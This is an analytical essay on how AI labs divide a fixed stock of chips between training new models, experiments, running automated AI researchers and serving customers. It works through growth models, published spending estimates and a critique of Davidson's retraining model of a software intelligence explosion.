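# Dividing fixed compute between training new AI models and running automated AI researchers

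## What competes for a fixed stock of AI chips

Companies that build frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, control large stocks of specialised chips. They train new models on these chips, test research ideas on them and use them to answer customers' queries. The industry calls the computing power that the chips supply "compute". Lately the chips have taken on another job, which is to run AI models that do part of the AI research themselves. At Anthropic, AI systems did about 1% of research and development work on their own in March 2026, with people overseeing them only in broad terms, and 26% by August, according to company figures that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

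*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that new chip technology takes many months to reach production and that new factories take years. Over weeks or a few months, then, a company's stock of chips is close to fixed, and a chip-hour used for one job can't be used for another. How a company divides its chips affects how fast its AI improves, and this effect compounds once the AI does the research.

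### The budget

Take a single cluster of chips and suppose that it does everything. Its uses are these:

| Use | Share of compute | What it yields | When it helps research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a successor | $s_{\text{train}}$ | A new model with the latest algorithms built in | After the run ends |
| Experiments | $s_{\text{exp}}$ | Evidence about which research ideas work | As results come in |
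| Running automated researchers | $s_{\text{res}}$ | Ideas, code, experiment designs, analysis | At once |
| Generating synthetic data | $s_{\text{data}}$ | Training material that AI models write | After a training run has used it |
| Serving customers | $s_{\text{serve}}$ | Revenue | After the revenue has bought more chips |

Over any stated period the shares must satisfy

$$s_{\text{train}} + s_{\text{exp}} + s_{\text{res}} + s_{\text{data}} + s_{\text{serve}} = 1.$$

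The share of compute that goes to training depends on the period measured. A company that uses every chip for training for one month and then for research for the next three has a training share of 100% in the first month and 25% over all four. Training here includes both pretraining, the long stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training, the later stages that shape its behaviour and improve particular skills.

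An automated researcher is a running copy of a model that does research people would otherwise do. It uses chips both to think and to run experiments that test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat thinking and experiments as separate inputs to research. If more thinking can't readily replace experiments, a growing number of automated researchers sharing a fixed set of chips may get little done.

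Serving customers can eventually help research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. But over a period too short for the chip stock to grow, serving customers only takes chips away from the other four uses.

### The feedback loop

Experiments and automated researchers produce better algorithms, which the company later uses to train a better automated researcher. That researcher finds further improvements faster, and the company trains again. In Cunningham and colleagues' diagrams of this loop, training compute helps determine how capable the models are, while experiment compute and the compute that runs researchers help determine how fast algorithms improve.

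One measure of algorithmic progress is the amount of training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or between nine and ten halvings. This figure concerns only how well a model predicts text, and efficiency gains on a small old model may not carry over to large new ones. Each halving has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so it is called a software doubling. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company with 100,000 chips and algorithms twice as efficient as last year's has the effective compute of 200,000 chips running the old ones.

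A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better algorithms and data, with the stock of chips held fixed. Each round of improvement makes the next one quicker. If automation made progress ten times faster but the pace then held steady or slowed down again, that would not count.

### Research input against harder ideas

Economists had a model for this kind of process well before anyone applied it to AI. In the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

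$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the efficiency of the best known algorithms, $R$ is research input and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if $\lambda = 1$, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if $\lambda = 0.5$. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which falls as $A$ rises if research input stays the same, as it would with a fixed staff of human researchers.

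A staff of automated researchers grows as it works. Suppose that each doubling of $A$ allows the same chips to do twice as much research, so that $R = s_{\text{res}}\,C A$, where $C$ is the company's total physical compute. Leaving experiments aside, the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(s_{\text{res}}\,C)^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Now everything turns on whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ goes by the name of returns to research. Above one, the growing workforce outruns the growing difficulty and progress accelerates; below one, difficulty wins. (Readers who go to Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, should know that his $r$ is the whole exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. It crosses one at the same point and otherwise takes different values.)

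Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. Physical limits would intervene before then, but how far away they are is an open question. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. If $r$ is the number of software doublings that each doubling of cumulative research produces, it is about 0.6 in the first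 case and 1.7 in the second.

Estimates of the real value fall on both sides of one. Forethought put it at roughly 1 to 4 on historical data, then cut the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for the number of chips no longer growing. Chan and colleagues rely on central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, one of which has an uncertainty interval of 0.4 to 2.7. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the return on running AI researchers more efficiently from the return on widening the set of research tasks that AI can do at all, and requires both to exceed one for an explosion. It estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for wider ability, and 49% of its simulations end in an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues study the present, when research is only partly automated, and find the loop too weak so far. One more point on an index of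 model capability has been raising research productivity by about 9%, while a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15%.

I wouldn't be right to call any of these a measurement of the fixed-chip case.

They all draw on years in which the numbers of chips and researchers both grew, so some of the progress they credit to research may be due to the added chips. The estimate of $r$ also depends on how compute is divided. One way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Research input is an average of people, experiments and running AI researchers, weighted by each one's share of spending. For the share that goes to running AI researchers, the table of evidence in Cunningham and colleagues lists "No data available."

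In the growth equation, the researchers' share, $s_{\text{res}}$, multiplies the speed of progress but does not change the exponent. A company that permanently gives half of its research chips to training would progress more slowly at every level of $A$, but $r$ would stay on the same side of one. The split would therefore not prevent an explosion by itself, but this result assumes that research input rises as soon as someone finds a better algorithm.

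Some improvements do work that way. Software that runs an existing model on less compute yields more researchers within days. But a better training method doesn't improve the copies already running, because they were trained with older algorithms. A more accurate equation is $R = s_{\text{res}}\,C A_{\text{model}}$, where $A_{\text{model}}$ is the efficiency built into the current model and catches up with $A$ only when the company retrains. Between training runs, $A_{\text{model}}$ stays constant while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows even if $r$ is well above one. Closing the gap between $A$ and $A_{\text{model}}$, the deployment lag, takes chips that the simple models don't account for. Tadepalli acknowledges that "compute" in his model means only the compute that runs researchers, and he leaves the allocation of compute among all its roles to future work.

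### Delay and forgone research

A company that retrains its model has to wait until the run ends to use the new one. It also gives up some research, because the chips that train the new model could have been running automated researchers and experiments. Much of the literature discusses the delay but not the lost research, or treats the two as one problem.

Chan and colleagues put the delay at three months or more for current frontier training runs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) has separate terms for the size of an improvement and the time before it adds to research ability. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. Ord proves that, however large the gain from each cycle, progress cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the generation time reaches a minimum and each cycle multiplies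 capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential, though it could still be very fast.

Forethought argues that training runs can get shorter. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can train for one third as long and still make its effective training run ten times larger. On this view, training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. The argument is reasonable, but it only addresses how long training takes. Forethought's report lists training time and limited compute for experiments as the two main obstacles, and does not separately count the research that training displaces.

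Renting shows the difference. A company that rents a second cluster for its training run waits just as long for the new model and gives up no research on its own chips. On a fixed stock, it has to choose. Suppose a run takes as much computation as the whole cluster delivers in a month:

| Chips given to training | Wait for the new model | Research chips still at work | Cluster time taken from research |
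|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 month | None | 1 month |
| Half | 2 months | Half | 1 month |
| One tenth | 10 months | Nine tenths | 1 month |

The duration of a training run can vary tenfold while the total chip time it uses stays the same. A faster run therefore saves chip time only if it uses less computation in total.

The research lost when chips are used for training depends on how many automated researchers those chips could run. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the chips that train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute for running models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models. But an early automated researcher might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought,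 in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The loss also depends on $\lambda$. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, halving their number slows progress by much less than half, about 29% at $\lambda = 0.5$. Tom Davidson's model of retraining, in which half the compute goes to training, is one of the few attempts to include this loss in the feedback loop.

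### Where the categories blur

Training and running automated researchers are harder to separate in practice than in a budget. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training behind much recent progress in mathematics and coding, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from whether they succeed. Making the attempts means running the model, just as answering a customer's question does, so a large part of this training is physically the same activity as running a researcher. Classifying chip-hours by purpose works better, with attempts counted as training if they are used to change the next model. But purpose is ambiguous when a company trains on the records of its automated researchers' ordinary work, because the same chip-hours produce both research and training data. Somebody then has to decide where to count them so that the shares add up to one.

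The boundary between experiments and other training is also unclear. In the spending estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, experimental compute means training that did not directly affect the weights (the learned numbers inside a model) of any public product. By that rule, nobody can classify a large trial run until the company decides whether to release the result. A model that a company trains solely to do the company's own research, and never sells, would always count as an experiment, even though it is the successor model in the feedback loop.

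## How AI companies divide their compute now

No AI company is known to publish how it divides compute among training, experiments and running automated researchers, but outsiders have estimated the share that goes to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

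### From spending to a training share

The OpenAI figure starts from documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. According to Epoch AI, the nonprofit research group that published all three estimates, journalists reported that OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of the research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, and so estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, or $5 billion of research and development compute including training.

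The guess makes little difference. Assuming three years instead of two would lower the final runs' share from 9.6% to 8%, and assuming no spreading would raise it to 12%. A bigger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research", so Epoch AI added the two together. The $3 billion that OpenAI called training is about six times what Epoch AI thinks the final runs cost, so most of it probably paid for trial runs and unreleased models. The documents also relied on projections for the last three months of the year.

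GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is the largest item in the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a total between about $130 million, using all three low values, and nearly $1.2 billion, using all three high values. The actual cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the uncertainty about this one model could still change OpenAI's share by several percentage points.

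MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) each final run needed. They turned operations into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

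Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of $10^{25}$ operations on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $22 million. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

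To estimate how this uncertainty affects the final shares, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Each of the 50,000 repetitions applied one price and one set of utilisation rates to every model, so an error in a draw affects all of a company's models at once and doesn't average out. Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation because it consists largely of running the model. The article gives the range for reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make reinforcement learning about three times as expensive per operation.

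The last step matches spending to models. Companies pay for training some months before a release, so Denain and Wu shifted the release window one quarter later, comparing MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025. If the real gap is longer than a quarter, the method compares older training runs with later spending, which would make the training share look too small at a fast-growing company.

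| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Extra compute for other research if the runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 11% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 29% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 14% |

The last column is calculated from the shares. If final runs take 9.6% of the budget, stopping them lets the other uses grow from 90.4% to 100% of the budget, an increase of 11%.

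MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this estimate is too low because it excludes Hailuo's training cost while still counting its research cost in the total. Z.ai's real share is probably lower than the calculated 12.3%, because its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

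Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively more on training, since they can copy what works and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Frontier companies matter most for automated research, and OpenAI is the only one in the sample. Its figure is also old. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that training a reasoning model such as o1 added between 1% and 30% to the compute already spent on its base model. If companies now spend much more on reinforcement learning for the models they release, final runs may take a larger share of compute than in 2024.

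These are shares of spending, and shares of computation would differ. Experiments waste more of their chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would perform about 18% of the operations. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, spending is arguably the more useful measure, because a chip sitting idle between two experiments is still unavailable for training.

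### What stopping the runs would free

If a company spent the same share of its research and development compute on final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, cancelling those runs for a year would give it 11% more compute for other research. Under the growth equation in the previous section, research would go 11% faster if doubling research input doubled the pace of progress ($\lambda = 1$), and about 5% faster at $\lambda = 0.5$. That is a modest gain for a year without new models. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 would have taken about 35 days if they had used all of its research and development compute.

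A training run can take a much larger share of a company's compute while it lasts than it does averaged over a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total compute at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the total was around 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training. The run would then have used between a fifth and a half of the company's chips, counting those serving customers. Halting a run like that would free a lot of compute for a few months, but the gain averaged over a year would be small.

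The 9.6% figure is also a minimum for the training share, because it excludes successor models that a company keeps for its own use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it used internally and had not released. A company could therefore retrain its automated researchers every few months and still appear to spend very little on final runs.

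AI companies could potentially free more compute for research by serving fewer customers than by cutting back on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, about three quarters of its compute spending had gone to research and development. Its research compute still grew about threefold, because its total compute had grown to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2025. With an even split, OpenAI could double its research compute by no longer serving customers, but it would lose most of its revenue. Epoch AI's announcement also gives totals for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, but divides only OpenAI's compute by use.

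### Agents in the laboratories' own research

Most use of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) in the laboratories' own research came after the 2024 figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours the company's agents run with the hours its staff work. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Most of these agents were not fully automated researchers. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

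OpenAI does not give the share of its compute that these agents use, but it does give their cost at the prices outside developers pay. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If use follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest, a rough estimate of the average is $3,800 a day, or $1.4 billion a year for a thousand researchers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Each thousand researchers would account for just under 3% of that at outside developers' prices, and less at OpenAI's own cost.

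The guess depends heavily on the few heaviest users, and use was rising quickly. For a research staff of 2,000, it would put researcher compute at perhaps 5% of the total, close to the 7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that went to final training runs. If the guess is even roughly right, both uses were small next to experiments and serving customers. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, when the company began counting. So far, experiments have not declined as the number of agents has grown, though OpenAI's supply of chips grew over the same period.

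Anthropic has disclosed more about how many agents it runs than about how much compute they use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That count isn't enough to work out how many chips the agents used, because agents share chips and the compute each one needs depends on the size of its model and how much it writes.

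In the week of July 13 to 20, Anthropic spent about 6% of its compute for AI research and development on safety, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports. For "AI-driven" research and development, the share was about 12%. If the total includes AI-driven research, that research used at most about half of the compute, a limit that Anthropic did not publish. At half, its safety work alone would account for the whole 6%. If safety took 4% of the compute for human-led research, the AI-driven share of the total would be a quarter. The limit is only a loose guide to the compute that runs automated researchers, since the AI-driven figure may also include the experiments they launch.

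On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, because early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Within a week, OpenAI's researchers had moved most of the freed compute to training and experiments on other models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that the other models already had about three times Astra's allocation, so the total fell by about 2%. The data cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether any of the rest of Astra's lost chips went to running more agents.

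### What the companies keep private

Anthropic has some of the missing numbers and has shown them to outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The evidence it saw included training compute in many areas of research and spending on inference for agents over time, according to a summary that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the compute for experiments would bring those figures close to the three-way split. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give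 others "a road map" for going faster, in a statement that KSL quotes in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's public conclusions provide only indirect evidence about the split. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It also found no sign that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would block further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this second finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

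Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up AI itself caused. On his reading METR attributes 80% of it to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for the added compute brings AI's share below 50%. He illustrates this with a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

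$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

In this model, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by about 1.46. If Tadepalli is right, AI would speed up research less at a company that could not add chips than it has at Anthropic. His argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and a published history of Anthropic's experiment compute would test it directly.

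Stock-market filings may supply some of the missing data. Denain and Wu hoped for new data from listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic, and KSL reported in November 2026 that Anthropic planned to go public that month. A prospectus like those of MiniMax and Z.ai would give a reliable total for research and development compute, which outsiders could again compare with the estimated cost of final runs. It would not separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used to run automated researchers. The compute forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario for the next few years of AI development, divides compute among these uses, but its figures are projections.

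## Davidson's model, in which half the compute retrains the AI

AI companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so anyone who models retraining has to assume a split. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, assumed half for training and half for research. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), he asks whether progress could keep accelerating if a company had to train each new generation of automated researchers. He calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its methods. He concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. A theoretical argument gives a delay of about 20%, while a pair of spreadsheets gives a factor of about three.

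### The sixth doubling

The theoretical argument rests on the number of times software has to double before the pace of software progress doubles. Call it $N$. Davidson's rough median is 5, though he thinks it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10. If $S$ is the level of software, starting at 1, and $g_0$ is its initial growth rate, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = g_0 S^{1/N}, \qquad \text{time until } S \text{ becomes infinite} = \frac{N}{g_0}.$$

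Real software would reach some limit first, but the time to infinity is convenient for comparing scenarios. It is proportional to $N$, so raising $N$ by 20% makes the explosion take 20% longer.

Davidson then adds retraining as a second step. Suppose the research for a new model takes 12 months and training takes 3, so each generation takes 15 months. Five software doublings cut the research to 6 months. If training still takes 3 months, a generation takes 9 months, but doubling the pace requires 7.5. The company therefore needs a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the compute, in 1.5 months. Retraining thus raises the number of doublings needed to double the pace from $N$ to $N+1$, an increase of $1/N$. In the median case, the number rises from 5 to 6, or by 20%. In a very fast scenario, it rises from 1 to 2, or by 100%. The proportional increase is largest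 in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

A company that used every gain to make its models smarter would never get the time per generation below 3 months. Forethought's longer report on software intelligence explosions shows that if each training run takes a fraction $k$ of the time of the one before, the total training time stays within the length of the first run divided by $1-k$, however many runs there are. If the first run takes two months, that limit is 20 months at $k = 0.9$ and 8 months at $k = 0.75$. Shorter runs also have to be technically possible. Each update to a model's weights during training has to wait for the previous one, and Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies can't spread the work across enough chips at once.

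Davidson models research and training as happening one after the other, although he acknowledges that in reality they overlap. On a single cluster, this means that every chip does research and then every chip trains. In the example above, training takes a fifth of each generation, and still does after both steps have halved. The research lost during training slows every generation by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect $N$. If the steps overlap, the company waits less between models, but the training run has to take chips from ongoing research.

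The count of six also leaves something out. Researchers have to find the sixth doubling like any other, and finding it makes the next idea harder to find, even though it doesn't make any model smarter. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), a follow-up published that August, has the parameters needed to estimate how much this matters. It uses $p$ for the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of automated researchers doubles, and $r$ for the returns to research, and relates them to $N$ by

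$$\frac{1}{N} = p\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right).$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 2.5$, the formula gives an $N$ of 5.6. The follow-up uses 5 as a very rough median.

Let $v$ be the pace of research and $A$ the efficiency of the best algorithms. If the company shortens its runs in step with its research, the length of a run is proportional to $1/v$, and the effective compute that goes into each model is proportional to $A/v$. The pace then satisfies

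$$v \propto \left(\frac{A}{v}\right)^{p} A^{-p/r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \propto A^{1/(N(1+p))}.$$

Retraining therefore raises $N$ to $N(1+p)$, not to $N+1$ as in Davidson's model. At $p = 0.3$ the penalty is 30% and no longer depends on $N$. His main conclusion still holds, because progress still accelerates whenever $r$ is above one. The correction is small in his median case but large when $p$ is close to 1, as it seems to be in his spreadsheets.

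### A 100-day run, continued on half the chips

The spreadsheets begin just after a company has trained an AI that can do all of the company's AI research. The training run used $10^{29}$ FLOP and lasted 100 days. At 35% utilisation, that would require about 33 million H100 chips, roughly 20 times OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. Algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, which Davidson puts at around ten times today's pace.

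From then on, half of the chips that trained the model are used to search for better algorithms, and the other half continue its training, adding to the 100 days already done. Once algorithms are four times as efficient, each new FLOP counts as four effective training FLOP. The automated researchers' productivity rises in proportion to total effective training FLOP. In Davidson's other spreadsheet, there is no retraining, and every better algorithm improves the researchers immediately. He considers this appropriate for improvements such as better prompts, better tools and ways of running a model with less compute.

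Davidson describes the retraining model in words. Written as equations, with time in days, it comes to

$$\frac{dQ}{dt} = \frac{T}{60}, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{A}{200}, \qquad A = Q^{r}.$$

$Q$ is all the research done so far, $T$ is the effective compute that has gone into the model, and both start at 1. The 60 comes from Davidson's assumption that half of the chips would take about 60 days to double $Q$ if the researchers got no better. The 200 is the number of days half of the chips would take to repeat the original training run.

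These equations are a reconstruction, but with $r = 1.5$ they match his published figures closely. They give values of $T$ of 1.6, 2.6 and 13.2 on the three days for which he reports results:

| Days after the first model | Effective training FLOP (Davidson) | Multiple of the first model | Efficiency of the best algorithms (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $1.6 \times 10^{29}$ | 1.6 | 3.4 |
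| 100 | $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 200 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 13 | 52 |

The model improves little in the first two months, because two months of training on half the chips can't add much to 100 days on all of them. After that, better algorithms make each day of training more effective, and the improved model finds better algorithms faster. The last two columns show the deployment lag. By day 200, the best algorithms are 52 times as efficient as at the start, but the model doing the research has only 13 times the effective training compute, because much of its training used older algorithms.

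Davidson writes that effective training FLOP has grown 100-fold by day 200, but his table shows 13-fold growth by then. The equations agree with the table and give 100-fold growth only at about day 285.

His results for the time until software becomes infinite, in months, are:

| $N$ | Initial software doubling time | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | Multiplier | With retraining, 30-day first run | Multiplier |
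|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 3.4 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | not given | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Davidson gives $N$ two different definitions. Above the 100-day run's results, it is the number of software doublings needed to double the pace. Above the 30-day run's results, it is the number of software doublings that each doubling of cumulative research produces, which is the definition of $r$. The second must be a mistake, because a higher $r$ means a faster explosion, but his highest $N$ gives the slowest one.

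From these results, Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months, unless training runs have already become shorter or companies find large gains that need no retraining. He attributes the gap between his two estimates to the length of the first run. In the theoretical argument, companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. In the spreadsheets, research suddenly becomes ten times faster while training still takes 100 days. The smaller multipliers for a 30-day run support this explanation.

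That can't be the whole explanation, because even the 30-day run doubles the time. The follow-up's formula gives the four values of $N$ for $r$ of 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3 if $p = 1$, meaning that twice as many researchers get work done exactly twice as fast. At $p = 1$, retraining doubles $N$ even if the company keeps shortening its runs. The theoretical argument uses an $N$ based on $p = 0.3$. So part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much extra researchers achieve.

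### Lost research and deployment lag

Retraining slows the company in Davidson's model because its automated researchers run on older algorithms and half of its chips no longer do research. Davidson reports a single multiplier for both effects. If progress is proportional to research compute, halving that compute alone doubles the time needed for the same progress. A multiplier of 3.2 would then be a factor of 2 from the lost research compute times a factor of 1.6 from the older algorithms.

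This works only if the company that doesn't retrain has twice as much research compute, and Davidson is inconsistent about whether it does. He writes that without retraining, all of the compute goes to research, but also that in both spreadsheets software would double in 35 days if the researchers stayed as productive as on the first day. With $r = 1.5$, software doubles once cumulative research reaches 1.59 times its starting level. Reaching that level would take 35 days with half of the chips and only 18 with all of them.

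The results fit a common start at 35 days much better. From that start, the equations without retraining reach infinity after $60/(r-1) = 120$ days, or four months. Davidson's spreadsheet gives about five months, and calculating in coarse steps would explain the difference. If every chip did research, it would take two months. The 30-day results also support this start, because if lost research alone explained the multiplier of 2, the lag would account for none of it.

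| For $N = 3$ and a 100-day first run | Both spreadsheets start at 35 days | The one without retraining has twice the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Lost research | Left out; would add a factor of 2 | Factor of 2 |
| Deployment lag | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 1.6 |
| Delay compared with using every chip for research | Factor of 6.4 | Factor of 3.2 |

If the first column is right, as seems likely, the threefold delay comes entirely from deployment lag. Training also displaces research, which adds further delay. A company that could avoid retraining altogether would finish in about two and a half months, compared with 16.

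The factor of 2 for lost research is an upper estimate. The follow-up allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, with $\lambda = 0.6$, so halving all research compute lengthens the time by a factor of $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5. If training took chips only from the automated researchers and left experiments alone, the factor would be $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.2, and the company could lose much less than the spreadsheets imply. Davidson's note can't distinguish these cases because it has no separate compute for experiments.

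The two losses don't simply multiply, either. If the company rents enough chips to bring research back to full strength and leaves training as it was, the time to infinity in the reconstructed model falls from 15 months to 10, a speedup of 1.5 instead of 2. The researchers find better algorithms twice as fast at first, but they still have to wait for training to catch up.

### Other splits

Davidson chose the equal split without testing alternatives. Solving the same equations with other splits, for $r = 1.5$ and a 100-day first run, gives the following times:

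| Research share | Training share | Months until software becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 28 |
| 25% | 75% | 18 |
| 50% | 50% | 15 |
| 67% | 33% | 15 |
| 75% | 25% | 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 21 |

Using half the compute for training works well in Davidson's model. Extreme splits do badly because progress requires both better algorithms and training runs that use them. The split hardly matters when training gets between a quarter and a half of the compute. A training share of 10%, close to the lower bound for OpenAI in 2024, would add about six months.

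These results depend on $p = 1$, on treating researchers and experiments as one input, and on using no compute to produce training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI above human level would have to produce data better than any that exists, and that this would slow an explosion without stopping it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports some guesses that data generation uses around 20% of compute today. If that 20% came equally out of research and training, every process in the equations would run at 80% of its speed, and all the times would be 25% longer. The equations don't count the benefit of the better data the company would get.

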